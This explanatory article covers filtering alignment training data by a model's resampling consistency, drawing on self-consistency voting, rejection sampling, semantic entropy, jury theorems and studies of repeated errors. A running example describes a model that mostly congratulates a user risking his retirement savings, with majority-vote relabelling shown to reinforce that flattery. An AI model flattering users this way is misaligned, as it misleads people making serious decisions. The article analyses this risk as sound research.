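# Curating alignment training data by a model's own resampling consistency

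## What is a consistency filter, and what can it be applied to?

A consistency filter is a rule for selecting a language model's training data by how well the model's own outputs agree. A developer runs the model several times on the same prompt and counts how often the outputs match. This degree of agreement is the model's *resampling consistency* on that prompt. The developer uses it to decide whether to include the example in the next round of training, how much weight to give it, and sometimes how to label it.

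The filter can be applied to any of the usual data for alignment training, the stage that aims to make a model honest, helpful and unwilling to assist with serious harm. This data includes responses for the model to imitate, pairs of responses with the better one marked, and written critiques. The filter is attractive mostly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while generating another eight outputs is cheap. The risk is that the outputs come from the same model whose behaviour the training should change. Most of the methods were also developed on mathematics and factual questions, where agreement is easy to count and the answer can be checked afterwards. Often neither is true of questions about conduct.

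### Sampling and training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce replies that differ in wording or in substance. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding, and the reply is the same or nearly the same every time. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable.

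When alignment training starts, the model has already learned to continue text from an enormous corpus. The simplest way to adjust it is supervised fine-tuning on *demonstrations*, which are prompts paired with responses that somebody considers good. Training raises the probability of those responses.

A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, with the better one marked. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one. The older way to use such pairs is to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every response a score r. Developers fit it so that the scores predict human choices, usually by modelling the probability that a person prefers A to B as exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model towards high-scoring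 responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimises

```
−log σ( β·log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β·log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )
```

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that sets how tightly the frozen copy holds the model back. Training therefore raises w relative to l, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. This has an awkward consequence for dirty data. A pair with its label flipped counts as a pair the model has got wrong, so as training goes on it can pull harder than the sound pairs the model has already learned. That is one reason to want a filter in front of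 DPO at all.

Critiques come from constitutional training, a method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answers a harmful request, writes a critique of its answer against a stated principle, and rewrites the answer based on the critique. Fine-tuning then uses the rewrites as demonstrations. Later, the model compares two responses under a principle, and its choices become preference pairs.

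### Three measurements that can disagree

Suppose a user writes that he is about to put all his retirement savings into a friend's restaurant, and asks for an opinion. The human-written demonstration tells him plainly that he could lose everything, and suggests investing only what he can spare. Before training on this example, a developer samples the model eight times on the same prompt. One reply gives the warning, while the other seven congratulate him.

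The *reproduction rate* is the share of samples that match a given target. Here the target is the warning and the rate is one in eight, or 12.5%. This is the natural score for demonstrations because each one already includes a target. SliCK, for example, sorts factual questions by how often a model already answers them correctly.

The *vote share* is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is good. Seven of the same eight samples congratulate, so the vote share is 87.5%. Calculating it requires no target, which is why it appeals to people who have prompts but no labels. If both measures use the same samples and the same test for a match, the reproduction rate can never exceed the vote share, and the two are equal only when no other answer is more common than the target. A high reproduction rate therefore guarantees a high vote share. But the vote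 share can be high even when the reproduction rate is low, as it is for the restaurant prompt.

*Verdict repeatability* measures how consistently the model judges between replies. The developer shows the model the warning and one of the congratulations, asks which is more honest, and repeats the question eight times. If the model picks the warning every time, verdict repeatability is 100%, even though the model itself hardly ever writes that reply. If it splits five to three, the score is 62.5%, which is almost no evidence of a consistent preference. With two possible verdicts, the score cannot fall below 50%, and a fair coin would average about 64% over eight tosses.

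The same prompt therefore scores 12.5%, 87.5% or 100% depending on what is measured, and the choice of measurement determines how the prompt is used. A rule that keeps only demonstrations similar to what the model often produces would discard the warning. A rule that trains on the majority answer would teach the model to congratulate, and a rule that accepts repeatable verdicts would label the warning as preferred.

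Real models sometimes reject their own answers. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that in September 2023 ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. They asked several models both to produce answers and to judge them, and measured how often the two agreed. The rate was 76% for GPT-4 across five tasks, and 52% for the smaller Alpaca-30B on a task about harmful questions, where chance is 50%. These are old models and the rates will have changed, but nothing in the design of newer ones forces answers and verdicts to agree. Li and colleagues left the GPT models out of the harmful-questions task because those models returned the same stock reply whatever the input, which would get a perfect score if consistency were measured by vote share.

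### Where the filter comes from

Agreement among samples was first used to answer questions, without any training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason step by step, sampled up to 40 solutions per problem, and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B answered 40, but two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

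The method, *self-consistency*, assumes that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that solution, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the model gave its solutions similar probabilities. Counting final answers provides information that the probability of a single solution does not. Near the end of the paper, they suggest using the vote to make better fine-tuning data, which is an early form of the consistency filter.

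Training on selected samples has a separate history under the name *rejection sampling*, in which a model generates many responses and is trained only on those that pass a test. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses an answer key as the test. In each round, the model writes a solution to each problem, and the original model is fine-tuned on the solutions whose final answer is correct. The fine-tuned model then writes the solutions for the next round. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

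The loop, like every filter of this family, gets no training examples from problems the model always fails, so progress stops when the model runs out of new problems it can solve. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by showing the model the correct answer to a failed problem, having it write a solution that led there, and deleting the hint from the training example. This fix still requires the answer key. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, notes that this kind of training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

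When no answer key exists, a reward model can select the responses instead. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples K responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on the kept responses, and repeats. The reward model was trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, so its evidence came from people rather than from the model being trained. It picked the response people preferred in about 75% of held-out pairs.

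The third ancestor predates language models of this kind and comes from semi-supervised learning, where developers have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Pseudo-labelling* lets a classifier label the unlabelled examples and trains it on those labels, often only where its confidence passes a threshold. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold at 95% for most of its image experiments. It takes a label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the classifier to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. With 250 labelled pictures from a standard ten-class collection, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of about 50%, compared with about 5% for FixMatch. Confidence alone did poorly, and much of the gain came from training the classifier to give the same answer under distortion. The labelled pictures also stayed in training throughout.

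A consistency filter combines parts of three earlier methods. It takes voting from self-consistency, the cycle of sampling, selecting and retraining from rejection sampling, and the threshold from pseudo-labelling. Unlike STaR, which checks samples against an answer key, or RAFT, which uses a record of human preferences, it has no external standard for which samples are good. In its purest form, it also does without the labelled examples that FixMatch relies on. Self-consistency has no external check either, but it doesn't retrain the model, so a bad vote produces only one wrong answer. In a consistency filter, a bad vote enters the training data and changes the model used for the next vote.

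How much of the human check is lost depends on the data. When a developer filters human demonstrations by reproduction rate, people still wrote all the remaining responses, and the model only influences which ones are kept. But if the labels come from vote share, there may be no human involvement at all.

### Agreement in open-ended text

Counting votes is easy when the answer is a number such as 25, but two replies about a restaurant investment will almost never match word for word. Counting only exact matches would treat eight versions of the same warning as eight different answers.

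One remedy is to group samples by meaning before counting them. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. They use a smaller language model to test this, and its results matched hand labels 93% to 96% of the time on two question-answering sets. They then compute *semantic entropy*, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each cluster. It is zero when all samples mean the same thing and grows as the probability spreads across different meanings. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the strings is 0.94, and merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

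Entropy and vote share are related but not interchangeable. Eight samples that split four to four have a vote share of 50%, and so do eight samples in which four agree and the other four each give a different answer. But their entropies, estimated from the counts, are 0.69 and 1.39 nats. The model has two settled answers in the first case and one answer with a lot of noise in the second, so a developer might well want to treat them differently.

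In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) showed that an estimate from cluster counts alone works about as well as one that uses the model's probabilities, so the method needs only the sampled text. They also extended the method to whole paragraphs. Comparing resampled biographies directly fails because one version discusses family where another discusses work, so they split the text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured agreement on the answers.

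Clustering can still go wrong. One of their questions asked when a television service launched, and the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, making the model look uncertain when it was not. This is only a nuisance with dates, but when the replies concern conduct, how finely they are grouped can decide the result. Suppose eight replies all decline a dangerous request, and three of them also offer a safer alternative. Counted as refusals, they have a vote share of 100%. A two-way test of meaning would probably separate them, since the fuller reply implies the bare refusal but not the reverse. The top share would then drop to 62.5%, with the less helpful version in the lead. There is no formula for choosing the right count, so somebody has to make a value judgement about which differences matter.

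Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the samples into one prompt and ask the model to choose the most consistent response. This works even when no two samples match. Given several lists of names, for example, the model can pick the list whose entries appear most often in the others. On GSM8K, with eight samples from PaLM 2-L, the method scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% under greedy decoding to 67.7%. Changing the order of the samples barely affected the results. With sixteen samples instead of eight, the model's choice matched the ordinary vote less often, perhaps because the model counts poorly over a long prompt.

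This method has two drawbacks for filtering. It returns a choice but no score, so the developer would need to add a step to get a number to compare with a threshold. Also, the most typical response may not be the best. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, overlap with human-written summaries rose by one to three points on the main measures.

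*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) surveys and tests training signals that need no labels. It still lists answer format as a limit on the whole approach, because mathematics has clear answer formats but many general tasks lack a suitable rule for voting.

### Choices that change the score

A resampling score depends on both the model and how it is measured. With eight samples, the score changes in steps of 12.5 percentage points and depends heavily on chance. If a model matches a target 60% of the time in the long run, it will still match in three or fewer of eight samples about one time in six, and a filter that requires at least half to match will reject the example. A reply that the model gives one time in twenty will be absent from eight samples about two times in three. More samples help but take more compute. Wang and colleagues found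 that five or ten samples gave most of the gain in accuracy, though identifying the most common answer takes fewer samples than measuring its share precisely.

Temperature matters at least as much. At zero, every prompt scores close to 100%, so the filter can't tell them apart. At a high enough temperature, agreement drops sharply even on easy questions. Kuhn and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones best at 0.5, while earlier work on the same problem had used 1.0. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore of little use at another.

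The developer can also vary the prompt, though this measures more than resampling consistency, which holds the prompt fixed. It also produces a different kind of variety. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K with the model LaMDA-137B. Shuffling the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and voting over the greedy answers gave 19.2% accuracy, only slightly better than the 17.1% from a single greedy answer. Voting over 40 samples from one fixed prompt gave 27.7%. Rewording the question can also reveal inconsistency that resampling a single prompt would miss, since a model might give the same opinion eight times under one phrasing and the opposite opinion eight times under another. He and colleagues describe a method that rewards an answer for winning the vote under both the original wording and a paraphrase.

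### Keep, drop, weight, relabel

A filter can use an example's score in four ways. One is a *keep* rule, which admits only examples that pass a test. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B only on cases where its answer and its verdict were consistent. Over three rounds, its consistency rate rose from 65% to 94%, and from 52% to 83% on harmful questions, while training on the unfiltered cases left the average at 63%. The rise in consistency is not very surprising, since the filter selects for it, but answer quality also improved by 16% on average, without any labelled data.

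A *drop* rule keeps every example unless the score gives a reason to remove it. If every example has a score and there is a single threshold, keep and drop rules select the same examples. They differ when some examples have no usable score, such as long replies that the clustering cannot handle, because a keep rule excludes those examples while a drop rule keeps them. A drop rule can also remove the examples with the highest agreement instead of the lowest, on the ground that the model has nothing left to learn from them.

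*Weighting* avoids the cliff at the threshold. Every example stays, and the score sets how strongly it pulls on the model.

*Relabelling* goes furthest, because it changes what the example teaches. The most frequent answer becomes the target, or the most frequent verdict decides which of two responses counts as better. The new label can also be soft, such as the average of five sampled judgements that Bai and colleagues tried when using a model to compare responses. Methods often combine these actions. For example, *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) drops problems without a clear majority, labels the most common answer as preferred and the least common as rejected, and weights each pair by the gap in votes. On the restaurant prompt, a relabelling rule with a threshold of 75% would replace the human warning with a congratulation.

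## When does agreement among a model's samples show that an answer is good?

Agreement among samples shows which answer a model is most likely to give. It is evidence that the answer is good only if the model's most likely answers to that kind of prompt are usually good, and counting samples cannot show whether this is so.

### What a large vote returns

Write p(a) for the probability that a model gives answer a to a certain prompt at a certain temperature. Each sample uses fresh random draws, so once the model and the prompt are fixed, the samples are independent of each other. As their number grows, the share of samples that give each answer settles at p(a), and the most frequent answer becomes the one with the highest p(a). In the long run, the vote is therefore right exactly when

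```
p(right) > p(w)   for every single wrong answer w
```

The right answer wins a vote among samples if it appears more often than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the errors are spread. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme case in which the right answer wins with only 20% of the samples because the wrong answers all differ from each other.

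Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time on each of two problems. On problem A, the errors are scattered over twelve wrong answers at 5% each. On problem B, one wrong answer has a probability of 45%, and three others have 5% each. If ties are broken at random, the chance that the vote is right is roughly:

| Samples | Problem A (scattered errors) | Problem B (one wrong answer at 45%) |
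|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 79% | 44% |
| 100 | over 99% | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 4% |

Accuracy on problem B improves slightly at first, because even a small vote removes the three stray answers. After that, every extra sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With many samples, the right answer wins problem A with 40% of the vote and the wrong answer wins problem B with 45%, so a filter with a threshold between the two would keep only the wrong answer.

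The vote also needs many samples when the top two answers are almost equally likely. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with K samples, N possible answers and a gap of γ between the probabilities of the two most likely ones, the vote returns the most likely answer with probability at least 1 − (N − 1)·exp(−Kγ²/2). By this formula, guaranteeing a probability of 95% takes about 90 samples for problem A and about 3,500 for problem B. The formula is conservative, so fewer samples will usually be enough, but eight are clearly too few to identify the most likely answer reliably when the gap is five points.

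Scattered errors are common in mathematics. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples per problem from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 500 competition problems. The vote was right on 45% of the problems and barely improved after about 64 samples. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes resembled problem A. But the right answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems, so it often lost the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models with 16 samples per question and also found that, when the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples 43% of the time. A rule that relabels examples with the majority answer would train the model away from those right answers.

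Voting among a model's samples can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but on 56.6% of the questions it was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer. The average still rose because the losses were mostly small and a few of the gains were very large, up to 66 points on one question.

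Errors of conduct probably don't scatter the way arithmetic errors do. When only two answers are possible, every error is the same wrong answer, so the right one must appear in more than half the samples to be the most common. Many decisions in alignment data have this form, such as whether to comply or refuse, or which of two responses is better. Even open-ended replies may fall into a few groups. For example, the seven congratulations on the restaurant investment all count as the same wrong answer, even if their wording differs.

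### The jury theorem and its two conditions

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered jurors who choose between two verdicts by majority vote. If their judgements are independent and each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to any number of options, where each voter only has to be more likely to choose the right option than any other single option. The probability can rise slowly. In their calculations, when voters choose the right option with probability 0.40 and two wrong ones with 0.35 and 0.25, the right option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 61% with 51, and 97% with 1,001. If voters are most likely to choose a wrong option, the probability that the right one wins approaches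 zero as the number of voters grows.

Human jurors rarely meet the independence condition, because they hear the same witnesses and share many assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a resulting dilemma. If the theorem treats everything the jurors share as given, their judgements become independent. But this makes the competence condition implausible, because what they share may include a convincing liar, in which case each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

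Samples from one model on the same prompt share the model's weights and training data, and given all of these they are independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions and found almost no correlation within a problem beyond its difficulty (0.0007). Condorcet's independence condition therefore holds nearly perfectly, but nothing guarantees that the model is competent on any particular prompt. Extra samples average out random variation, but not the errors the model has learned. Using several different models as judges raises a separate problem, since their errors can also be correlated.

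Each vote also needs its own chain of reasoning from the start. Generating one chain and asking for the answer several times along the way saves compute, but the answers are not independent. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this shortcut with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. When three consecutive requests first returned the same answer without signs of hesitation, that answer was right only 50.5% of the time. The same chains, left to finish, reached the right answer 90.7% of the time. In a broader test with two models, changing the wording of the request changed the answer 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain.

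### Vote share as a measure of confidence

A filter uses vote share as a confidence score. The score is calibrated if answers with a vote share of 80% are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. In practice, a developer mostly needs to know what fraction of the answers above the threshold are right.

Even when most of a model's samples agree, close to half of the agreed answers can be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, 28% of high-agreement answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller model but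 was not more accurate. Ding suggests, without testing it, that alignment training may have concentrated the model's probability on single answers.

The models are older, the questions are hard, and a few questions seem to have faulty answer keys, so 48% is not a general error rate. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Correlations of this size are enough to rank answers roughly, but they don't justify trusting every answer above a threshold.

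Whether a vote-share threshold helps can depend on the model. Bahuguna sorted the GPQA questions by vote share. Qwen2.5-7B's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time when the vote share was at least 75%, compared with 33.9% when it was below 50%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so a 75% threshold would have selected answers no more accurate than those with vote shares below 50%. Llama was close to guessing on these four-option questions, and a model that guesses consistently still gets a high vote share.

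A developer therefore has to check calibration on labelled examples from the model and kind of prompt in question, and the labels should cover many prompts. Bay and Yearick calculated that, for estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, 10,000 samples of each problem give only about as much information as two independent ones, because problems differ so much in difficulty.

### Errors that repeat

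Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

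They then measured how well several methods could detect the errors. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low second score is expected almost by definition, since an error that never varies has no entropy to detect. More surprisingly, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The activations contained some evidence of self-consistent errors that the samples didn't, but less than for inconsistent errors.

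Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which could make repeated errors more or less common. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show which, because the two usually differ in size and training as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. The full study covers eight model configurations and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each configuration answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

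The main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from the samples, are identical. Turning on reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two sizes of Qwen3 on the five benchmarks), by a median of 13 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors might have come from harder problems. To check this, Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, by a median of 12 points.

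Turning reasoning on had two effects on voting that roughly cancelled out. Wrong answers coincided more often, but the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Both effects should also apply to a consistency filter. With reasoning on, the model produces fewer wrong answers, but each one is more likely to match enough other samples to pass the threshold. On MATH-500, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on than off. For the smaller model, the AUROC was 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off.

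One possible remedy, giving more weight to samples in which the model seems confident, showed no clear benefit in two studies. Wang and colleagues weighted votes by the probability of each solution and found no improvement. Althoubi later tested seven weighting methods, which used signals such as token probabilities, response length and hedging words. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none significantly improved on a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases.

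Bahuguna's measurements suggest why token probabilities help so little. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored its chosen option over the next best by odds of hundreds of millions to one. By the time the model writes its answer, its reasoning has apparently settled the choice, so it looks as confident in minority samples as in the rest.

### Why a useful filter can keep most of the errors

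Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from professional finance exams and on calculations from financial tables. They asked each question in its original form and in three altered versions, for example with the wording changed or the options reordered. They repeated this for up to ten kinds of alteration. Their score is therefore broader than resampling consistency. It runs from 0, when every answer differs, to 1, when all are the same, and they counted 0.8 or more as high. Their counts give this table:

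| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

The odds of an error are 801 to 1,577 in the low-consistency row and 1,213 to 19,579 in the high-consistency row, an odds ratio of 8.2. Low consistency is therefore a strong warning sign. Yet 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%, are in the high-consistency row, because that row is almost nine times as large.

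If a developer used these answers as training labels, keeping only the high-consistency row would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% while discarding just a tenth of the data. But two thirds of the discarded answers were right, and most of the wrong ones would remain in the training set. The model makes these remaining errors most consistently, so training on them is likely to reinforce them.

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.0 reduced consistent errors only from 5.2% to 5.1% of all observations. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors are deeply settled, but it is partly a result of how they calculate the score. For multiple-choice questions, the score uses the entropy of only four sampled answers, and one differing answer lowers it to 0.59. Only unanimous answers pass a threshold of 0.8 for these questions, so raising it to 1.0 removes nothing more. Sampling more answers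 per question might reveal some variation.

### Rewording the prompt or asking a second model

To test whether agreement persists when the prompt changes, Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions and again drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content across the shuffles on only 35% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The sample is small and the uncertainty ranges overlap, but some of the original agreement evidently came from the position of the options.

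Rewording the question is much less effective against errors that the model makes under any phrasing. In the finance study, Claude Opus 4.5 gave consistent but wrong answers on 6.4% of items when the question was paraphrased, and on 5.0% when the question stayed the same and only the reasoning instructions varied, which is the closest condition to plain resampling. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 5.3% and 4.9%.

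A second model looks more promising, because it may have learned different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They fed one model's answers into another and trained a classifier on both models' activations. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, this raised detection of self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, even a 3-billion-parameter second model gave a small improvement. But the classifier learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so the method needs some labelled data as well as another model.

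Other pairs of models share more of their errors. Zhang and colleagues found 159 items on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistent and wrong, compared with the roughly 45 they would expect if the models failed independently. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model. These percentages are not comparable with the 9.6%, which also counts questions that the second model got right. If a second model disagrees with an answer, that is a good reason to have a person look at the example. Agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

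### When there is no single right answer

All of this assumes that one answer is right, independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this an explicit condition of jury theorems, and notes that it is more controversial for values and preferences than for beliefs. Some alignment data meets this condition. A reply about medication either gives a dangerous dose or it doesn't, and whether a reply breaks a clearly written rule is often nearly as definite. But when a user asks whether to tell her dying father a prognosis he hasn't asked to hear, thoughtful people disagree, and there may be no right answer for a vote to find. In that case, p(right) has no meaning, so the condition for a correct vote can't be stated.

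A vote among people can have authority even when no independent fact makes one answer right. List and Goodin contrast the view that democracy is good at finding the truth with the view that a fair procedure itself makes an outcome right. The second view doesn't support a consistency filter, because the samples are not citizens with a stake in the result, and eight replies that all advise telling the father don't represent the interests of eight people.

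High agreement on such a prompt can show that the model will respond in much the same way nearly every time. This is useful to a developer who has already decided, on other grounds, how the model should respond and wants to know whether it does so reliably, but it gives no reason to prefer that response as a training target. On a question that divides thoughtful people, eight identical verdicts may even be a fault, if a better reply would explain both sides and ask what the father would want.

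Resampling one prompt also gives only weak evidence of a general disposition, as Ding showed for factual questions by shuffling the options. Seven congratulations in eight samples of the restaurant prompt might reflect a tendency to encourage people whatever they propose, or they might depend on the restaurant belonging to a friend. To find out which, the developer would have to change the prompt, for example by making the owner a stranger, and sample again.

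## Should a model be trained on demonstrations it can already reproduce?

A developer who filters demonstrations by how often the model reproduces them has to decide which rates to keep. Experiments on factual questions show that long training on answers the model never gives harms it, and that keeping only the answers it always gives also lowers accuracy. Neither result applies straightforwardly to behavior. A model that flatters its users will rarely reproduce any demonstration of frankness, so a filter that dropped demonstrations with low rates would remove the examples that could correct the flattery.

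### Sorting facts by how often the model gets them right

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the common suspicion that fine-tuning a model on facts it never learned in pretraining also teaches it to make things up. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without instruction training, and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database. Their sorting method, SliCK, takes three steps for each question.

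1. Write ten prompts, each of which puts four randomly chosen worked examples of the same type before the question.
2. Under each prompt, take one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers.
3. Compare the answers with the reference answer and assign the question to a category.

| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
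| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sample is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

SliCK changes the worked examples from prompt to prompt, so it measures something broader than resampling consistency. This variety was useful. With fewer than ten prompts, SliCK labeled as Unknown more questions that the model could answer after fine-tuning. In a preliminary comparison, a method that needs less compute, prompting the model to estimate how likely the reference answer is to be true, was also worse than SliCK at identifying facts the model lacked.

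### What removing unknown facts achieves

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. They stopped training either when accuracy on a separate development set peaked (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) or after 50 passes, when the model had memorised every example. The test questions did not appear in these training sets, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned earlier.

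Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose. But in sets of equal size, more Unknown examples also means fewer known ones, which alone could explain the drop. Removing the Unknown examples without replacing them avoids this problem. With early stopping, the removal barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes, models trained on the filtered sets were clearly more accurate, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples removed.

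The reason is that the model learned Unknown examples much more slowly. When early stopping ended the training, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the others. A regression over all the training runs gave

```
test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples)
                     − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples)
```

which accounts for 86% of the variation. Learning an Unknown example cost about as much as learning a known one gained. The damage even reached types of question that were absent from training, though the effects there were less than half as large. Learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at recalling who founded a company.

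So far this favours a filter, at least for anyone who trains for a long time. The next experiment cuts against a strict one. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on each category alone and on the natural mix of all four, again with equal numbers of examples:

| Training set | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
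| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% |

A filter that kept only HighlyKnown facts, which the model always gets right, would do worse than no filter, by 3.0 points with early stopping and 1.8 points after 50 passes. Most of the shortfall is in test questions about MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalls unreliably. It answered 60.1% of these correctly after training on HighlyKnown facts and 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown ones, while its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions barely differed. Apparently the model needs practice recalling facts it sometimes gets wrong, and HighlyKnown examples don't provide it. Some filters for reinforcement learning keep examples of middling difficulty for a similar reason. But with early stopping, even the best category beat the natural mix by only 0.1 points, which is hardly worth 170 model runs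 per example.

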